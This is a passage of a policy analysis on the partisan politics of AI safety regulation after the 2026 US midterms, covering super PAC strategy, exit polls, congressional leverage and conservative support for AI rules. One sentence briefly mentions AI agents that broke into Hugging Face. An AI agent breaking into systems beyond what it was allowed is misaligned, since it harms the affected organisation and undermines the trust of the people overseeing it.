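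The exit polls look more partisan. Voters who called AI a major factor in their decision backed Democrats by 65 to 33 percent. Some may have chosen a Democrat because of AI, but people who already disliked the president had an obvious reason to name AI, which he supports. The figure is better evidence that people who care about AI now mostly vote Democratic than that AI is the reason they do. A third of these voters still chose Republicans, enough to matter to a Republican in a close primary.

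### Public First's two-party design

Public First tries to avoid belonging to either party by giving each one its own super PAC, even when the two PACs' ads take opposite sides on Trump. According to Koltai's figures, the network gave $19.4 million to the Democratic committee and $8.2 million to the Republican one. More than $13 million of the Democratic money went to Alex Bores's race. Excluding that race, the Republican committee had more to spend.

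The design didn't win many close races for Republicans. Carlos De La Cruz, whom the network's Republican committee promoted in Texas, lost an open seat to Johnny Garcia, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The network's Democrats did better than its Republicans. Because the national swing was so large, these results are weak evidence of whether Republican voters reject candidates who want AI rules, especially since De La Cruz's ad never mentioned AI.

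A Republican legislator has some reason to trust a group that has helped her colleagues and doesn't ask her to defend Democrats. But her party's leaders may see the group's support for both parties as disloyal. After Leading the Future angered the White House by funding Democrats, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face," according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Popular Information thought the warning was working, because the network's first two ads promoted a "Trump Conservative" and attacked Bores. But Leading the Future went on to spend millions supporting Democrats, so the White House's anger did it little harm. Public First might be harmed more, since it also disagrees with the president about AI.

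Voters have more reason to be cynical. Few will see both sets of ads, but reporters can compare them, and a voter who learns that the same donors paid for praise of Trump and attacks on him may fairly conclude that the donors mean neither. The bigger weakness is that ads about immigration or Trump do nothing to keep opinion on AI bipartisan, because conservatives who watch them don't learn that some conservatives want AI audits. The two committees may preserve access in Congress, but only a campaign about AI aimed at Republicans can slow the split among voters. Public First's separate $15 million project for conservatives is the better hedge against that split.

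The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, takes another approach by having people from both parties speak under one name, which avoids contradictory ads. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, managed Republican senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign, and Riki Parikh of its lobbying arm used to work for Democratic senator Mark Warner.

### The case for siding with the Democrats

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and several have promised to act. Greg Casar said protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the House majority. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing," according to Miller and colleagues.

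Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony without Republican votes, for example about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and neither the 60-vote rule nor a veto can stop them. A Senate majority can also block nominees and decide which bills reach the floor, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). AI safety supporters who keep their distance from Democrats may have less say over which questions the committees ask.

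Choosing a side could also make AI matter more in elections, because voters could then tell the parties apart on it. In a 2013 book, the political scientist Patrick Egan found that parties in power pass more laws and spend more money on the issues the public associates with them. He also found that parties pay less attention to public opinion on these issues, because their activists care so much about them. If the public came to associate AI with Democrats, supporters could expect Democrats in power to pass more AI laws, but perhaps not the laws supporters wanted.

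The Democrats' mandate is doubtful. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit polls as showing that the election was a referendum on Trump, driven by the economy, and just over half of voters had an unfavorable view of the Democratic Party.

It is also uncertain what Democrats would stand for. In late 2025, three possible presidential candidates, Governors JB Pritzker, Josh Shapiro and Wes Moore, were offering tax breaks to attract data centers. By February they were retreating from that position, according to Axios (2026). A House Democratic staffer told Axios that simply condemning data centers risked making the party look "as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are." The governors could change their minds again if the polls move.

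### The case against

Safety supporters need at least four Republican senators to pass new rules, and eleven if Trump vetoes them. A closer alliance with Democrats would make each of those votes harder to get, because a Republican who voted yes would seem to be helping the other party. Partisanship is less risky when supporters are only defending state laws, because they can block a preemption bill without Republican votes.

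Democrats could get around the problem if they won the presidency in 2028, kept Congress and abolished the 60-vote rule. But Republicans could later repeal the law with a simple majority too. The Senate might not turn back quickly, since Democrats who won full terms in Texas, Kansas and Iowa will serve until January 2033, but the presidency can change hands sooner.

A law can also fail without being repealed. A president who saw the FRONTIER Act as the other party's project could license few of the outside assessors it relies on and never use the act's power to suspend dangerous work. The strongest reason to keep frontier rules from becoming one party's cause is that administrations of both parties will need to enforce them for decades.

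California, New York and Illinois, which have frontier AI laws, are all run by Democrats. Republican state legislators such as Fiefia have to persuade colleagues that a similar law isn't an import from California, and that gets harder each time a national Democrat claims the cause.

These arguments favor working with Democrats on hearings and investigations while keeping legislation bipartisan. Supporters may not be able to do both, because Republicans are unlikely to see a group as neutral when it asks for their votes if it helped prepare hostile hearings a few months earlier.

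### Conservatives who want AI rules

Conservative supporters of regulation have their own reasons for it and aren't just cover for Democrats. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump should listen to "the pro-family and child-safety movement, religious Americans, and workers." He blamed David Sacks, who wrote Trump's AI policy, for its unpopularity and called him a representative of Big Tech. After the midterms, Steinhauser said data centers stood for voters' fear of being replaced by AI and for corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs," according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

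In a December 2025 memo, Trump's pollsters Tony Fabrizio and Bob Ward urged Republicans to regulate AI at the federal level, and suggested that protecting children from it could turn a midterm defeat into a victory. Daily Kos' *Trump's personal pollster may find himself on the boss' naughty list* (2025), a hostile account on a liberal site, called the forecast farcical. The pollsters had described a policy to people before asking how they would vote, and the article was right that such questions are good for testing messages but poor at predicting elections. The memo is still evidence that people close to Trump thought regulation could fit his party.

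Many Republican candidates reached a similar view by the summer, at least about data centers. They called for "guardrails" and an end to tax breaks, according to Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*, citing Semafor. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "Data Center David," although both men wanted companies to pay for their own electricity. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make the state the center of AI development, said it would stop issuing new permits, but he still lost. Republicans could conclude that he switched too late, or they could conclude that switching doesn't help and leave the issue to Democrats.

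Conservative groups can tell Republican voters that AI rules are a conservative idea, a message Public First can't easily buy. But they have less leverage because the White House can offer them child-safety laws while still opposing audits of frontier AI. Trump's order against state AI laws already distinguishes between the two.

### What would show the split hardening?

Most of the warning signs would appear in 2027, before the presidential primaries make everything more partisan:

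| Measure | Late 2026 | Sign of a hardening split |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's question on concern about AI | 7-point gap, with moderates steady | moderates in both parties move apart too |
| keeping AI under human control | most people in both parties call it highly important | Republican support falls below half |
| sponsors of frontier AI bills | some pairs from opposite parties, such as Hawley and Blumenthal | new bills have sponsors from only one party |
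| Republican primaries | Fiefia won easily after the White House opposed his bill | Republicans who write AI bills lose because of them |
| state frontier laws | California, New York and Illinois | none from a Republican-run state by the end of 2028 |

Researchers could detect the problem earlier by describing the same audit bill to three groups of Republicans, telling one that Trump supports it, another that Democrats wrote it, and the third nothing about who backs it. If the answers hardly differ, voters are still judging the bill itself. The Center for American Progress did part of this when it labeled its power-cost proposal as Democratic, but it had no comparison group that saw the proposal unlabeled, so nobody can tell how many Trump voters the label put off.
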